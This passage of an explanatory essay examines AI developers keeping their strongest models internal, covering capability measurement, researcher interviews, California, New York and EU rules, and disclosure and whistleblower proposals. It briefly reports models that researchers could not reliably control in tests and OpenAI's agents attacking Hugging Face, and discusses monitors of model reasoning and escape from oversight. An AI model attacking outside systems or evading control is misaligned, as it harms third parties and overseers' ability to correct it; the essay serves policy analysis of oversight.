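Suppose one company's tokens average four bytes and its model scores 0.80, while another's average three bytes and its model scores 0.60. Both models predict the text equally well, at 0.29 bits per byte, although the second model's score looks much better. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's way of splitting text. OpenAI's own series is also in some doubt, because the company changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it,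 but he notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small.

Anthropic had published no comparable figures. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may be one reason, even though it is meant to keep shareholders informed. The quiet period after the company's stock market debut lasted until 14 December, and investors could also ask why a newly published number had been missing from its prospectus.

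Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal that developers agree on a level of perplexity, combined with other measurements, that none of them will go beyond until they can understand and monitor their models better. One possible condition for going further is a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He also wants shared rules for testing such models before anyone first uses them. Both ideas would apply even to models that never leave the company, so they are more relevant here than any rule about releases. But PYMNTS notes that he named no first limit or date, and competitors would have to trust each company's own measurements.

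### Why a company might keep its best model

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully contribute to building frontier AI. These interviews are the most detailed evidence on how researchers think about this choice.

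Competitive advantage was the most common reason for expecting secrecy, and 12 of the 25 participants brought it up. If a company sells its strongest model, its rivals can use it to catch up. They can also distil it by training their own model on its answers. One participant expected companies to distil their best model themselves and sell only the smaller copy, which would be cheaper to run and would reveal less.

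Ten participants mentioned the shortage of computing power. Chips serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One former employee of a frontier company guessed that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a company would have to charge customers ten times the cost of the computing to gain as much from selling it as from using it internally. Nobody has measured the real ratio, but Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic estimated an average fourfold productivity gain among its staff from Mythos Preview.

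The research advantage could grow. Pachocki says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, though he attributes most of the rapid progress of 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing. He thinks a sudden run of discoveries about pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. A company that expected such discoveries would have a strong reason to use its best model on its own research first.

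In public, developers usually cite the risk of misuse as their reason for keeping a model internal. Six participants expected companies to restrict access for fear of where the capability would spread. A company can supervise a few hundred employees much more closely than millions of customers, and it can withdraw a model from its own staff at once, as OpenAI did with its long-horizon model. Anthropic based its decision to withhold the full cyber abilities of its Mythos models on this argument.

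### Why it might release the model anyway

The main argument against withholding the strongest models is financial, and ten participants raised it. One of them, a startup founder, said that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. A company that withholds its best model may also lose customers to a competitor that does not. Anthropic must now also consider its public shareholders. IBTimes UK reported that the company's shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the morning the Axios article appeared, although the timing does not prove that the article caused the fall.

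Some participants thought companies could not keep such a capability to themselves even if they wanted to. Seven expected governments to intervene, and one, who works at a frontier company, predicted the FBI would raid it. Three thought departing employees, spies or independent discovery would spread the knowledge. Others pointed out that AI companies know little about most industries, so they may earn more by letting specialists find uses for a model.

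Secrecy also removes a source of correction. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often fix faults once the public can see them. Companies can hire outside testers, but these testers examine a model for only days or weeks and see only what the company lets them see.

Anthropic's reply to Axios contains the strongest objection. An internal model has fewer safeguards and more access than a public one, so an employee who misused it could do serious harm, and thieves have more reason to steal it because nobody can buy it. Kwon and Casper add that good protection, such as computers cut off from the internet and hardware that prevents copying, is expensive and slows research, so competition discourages it. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

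Keeping models internal is therefore a reasonable response to misuse by customers, but a poor one to the problem Axios's sources described. They said researchers could not reliably control the models in the companies' own tests, and an internal-only policy keeps the models inside those companies, where they may be given more work.

Mills reports a compromise in which companies would keep the full models internal and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. A chemist might submit a problem and receive an answer, but couldn't ask the model for anything else. This would preserve some income and limit misuse, but it would also make the model harder to test, because outsiders could see only the tasks the company chose to offer. Business Today reports that researchers warn internal testing and use would still carry risks.

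### What researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 20 of whom gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal and four expected public release. The other six gave mixed answers, for example that Meta would behave differently from OpenAI. Participants generally used "internal" to mean unavailable to the public or to customers, but not necessarily hidden from governments.

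The sample was small and unusual. The team invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven took part. They found some through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and others through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. These people have probably thought about the subject more than most researchers, and may take it more seriously. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. If two of the ten who chose "internal" had chosen "public" instead, the result would have been eight against six rather than ten against four.

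The classification adds some uncertainty because the team had Claude sort the answers into categories from anonymous transcripts. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for their own use. That count must use a looser standard, since the internal and mixed groups together contain only 16 people.

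Events since the interviews fit the mixed answers best. Anthropic sold the coding ability of its Mythos-class models but withheld much of their cyber ability, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but kept at least one research model internal. However, the interview questions were about models that could meaningfully contribute to building frontier AI, and companies may become more secretive as models contribute more to that work.

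### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which followed in December, both explicitly cover internal use. But they require a developer to publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which both laws define as making it available to someone else. A developer that keeps a model inside the company therefore never has to publish that report.

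Large developers must still publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model escapes human oversight. They must review those risks before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter, they must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of these risks. The public can therefore read how a company says it handles internal models in general, but not what it has told the state about the ones it has.

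The two states' laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines and in how they identify companies. California allows 15 days for reporting a critical safety incident and New York allows 72 hours, though both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also makes large developers register and renew their registration every two years. Its law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have compelled any of the disclosures made in 2026.

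European Union law is less clear. The AI Act does not expressly mention internal deployment, and Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers it. The best argument for coverage is that the Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. The Act would probably cover a model that is connected to the company's code and computers and doing real work, but probably not a trained model sitting unused on a server.

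Recital 97 also makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to such a product or service. A model that writes the training code for the next commercial chatbot seems to count as placed on the market, while one that only books meeting rooms does not seem to. A model that suggests research ideas is a harder case, because the company could argue that it would have built the product without them.

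The Commission's guidelines on these terms are not binding but will guide its enforcement, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. American companies might also argue that they use a model only in the United States. Pistillo thinks the Act could still apply to an AI system if staff in Europe use its output, such as research results.

If the Act does apply, companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a detailed report on each of their most powerful models. The report must describe how they have used the model to develop or test other models, and outline how they plan to improve the model over the next six months, including by using other AI. The code calls for public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks.

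| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers internal use | Yes | Yes, with a link to New York | Probably, once the model is part of a working system |
| Regular information | Quarterly summaries of internal risks | Quarterly summaries of internal risks | Safety framework; detailed report if the model counts as on the market |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if urgent | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
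| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Public sees | Framework; model report on release | Framework; model report on release | Summaries in some cases |

A federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further in one respect by letting the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights. But its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that ignored the request and kept the model internal permanently.

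### Where the rules fall short

Kwon and Casper studied these four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026 and found three weaknesses. One is that it is unclear which uses count. Neither state defines "extensively", so a company can describe months of heavy use as research and leave the regulator to prove otherwise. Similarly vague wording caused the dispute over whether Anthropic's own policy had required an earlier discussion of Mythos's risks.

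Another weakness is that the rules assume a finished product, while internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, but no single change was large enough to require a new report under the company's own criteria. OpenAI's long-horizon model is a real example of rapid change, as the company had altered the safeguards before the public heard of the problem.

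The quarterly timetable is slow by 2026 standards. Anthropic used Mythos widely in-house for 42 days before announcing it. If a company reports every 90 days and a model arrives at a random point in that cycle, a 42-day period will include a reporting date slightly less than half the time. Even then, the law requires a summary of risks but not the test results behind it.

Regulators still often need to know about a model before they can ask about it. The federal proposal would give officials strong powers to demand documents, but they would have to guess which company to ask. Officials could use New York's register to find out which companies to ask, but not which models those companies are running.

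EU regulators could face a similar problem. Kwon and Casper say that regulators would mainly receive the company's general safety framework for a purely internal model, because the detailed report is due only when a company places a model on the market. But they also accept a reading of Recital 97 under which most working internal models count as placed on the market. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, developers have an incentive to choose the reading that requires less of them.

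Incident reports help only if the developer knows what has happened. A 72-hour reporting deadline would not have helped OpenAI discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face any sooner. The first of Anthropic's three breaches took place more than 90 days before the company disclosed them. A deadline might have led Anthropic to report them sooner, but only if it had noticed them at the time and they were serious enough to meet the legal definition.

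### Proposals for disclosure

Kwon and Casper suggest basing legal duties on what a model does, such as work the company relies on or tasks that involve sensitive systems. That would stop companies from avoiding the duties by calling their work research, but the regulator would still depend on the company's description of how it uses the model. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones that need little computing.

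They also propose continuous records that inspectors could examine, and reports that include the underlying test data. One possible penalty is a ban on releasing products until the company's internal use complies with the law. That could work even against a developer that hides its best model, provided it still earns its money from weaker ones.

Charnock and colleagues concentrate on what a report should contain. They list questions about an internal model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and give priority to four:

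- How do its abilities differ from those of the public models?
- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

A company would report at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change. Under that rule, starting wide internal use of Mythos on 24 February would itself have been a reason to report.

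Companies have already published some of this voluntarily. Pachocki's graph partly answers the question about abilities, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. METR's review shows that useful comparisons across companies can be published too. It reported an average lead of about two months without revealing how far ahead any one company was. The share of training changes that humans review is more sensitive, because a low number would suggest that AI is already building its successors with little supervision.

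Besides spurring on competitors, mandatory disclosure may make a company look less carefully for faults it would have to publish. Charnock and colleagues think confidential reports can deal with most of these problems. That seems right for trade secrets, but the reports could still be inaccurate. They argue that developers have little incentive to mislead because the developers' published frameworks create a written record. But a record deters dishonesty only if someone later finds out the truth, and perhaps nobody will if the model never leaves the company. The state summaries have the same limitation, since outsiders cannot check confidential documents against what they later learn about a model.

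### Employees as a source

Employees can sometimes fill this gap because they see the models at work. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to give monthly updates on their investigations. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The RAISE Act has no equivalent.

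The protection clearly covers someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour, but it may not cover a pretraining researcher who sees an alarming jump in ability. Kwon and Casper point out that employees must also recognise a problem, understand that it matters legally and accept the risk to their careers. Even so, Kwon and Casper regard whistleblower protection as essential, since insiders may be the only reliable source on whether a company is breaking the rules.

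An employee who makes a protected report through the official channel can name the model and attach its test results, which would make the claim much easier to investigate, but the public might never hear of it. The people who spoke to Axios reached the public at once, but without evidence that readers could check. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, IBTimes UK reported. Legislators could ask them for the missing details in a hearing, though the witnesses would have to give up their anonymity.
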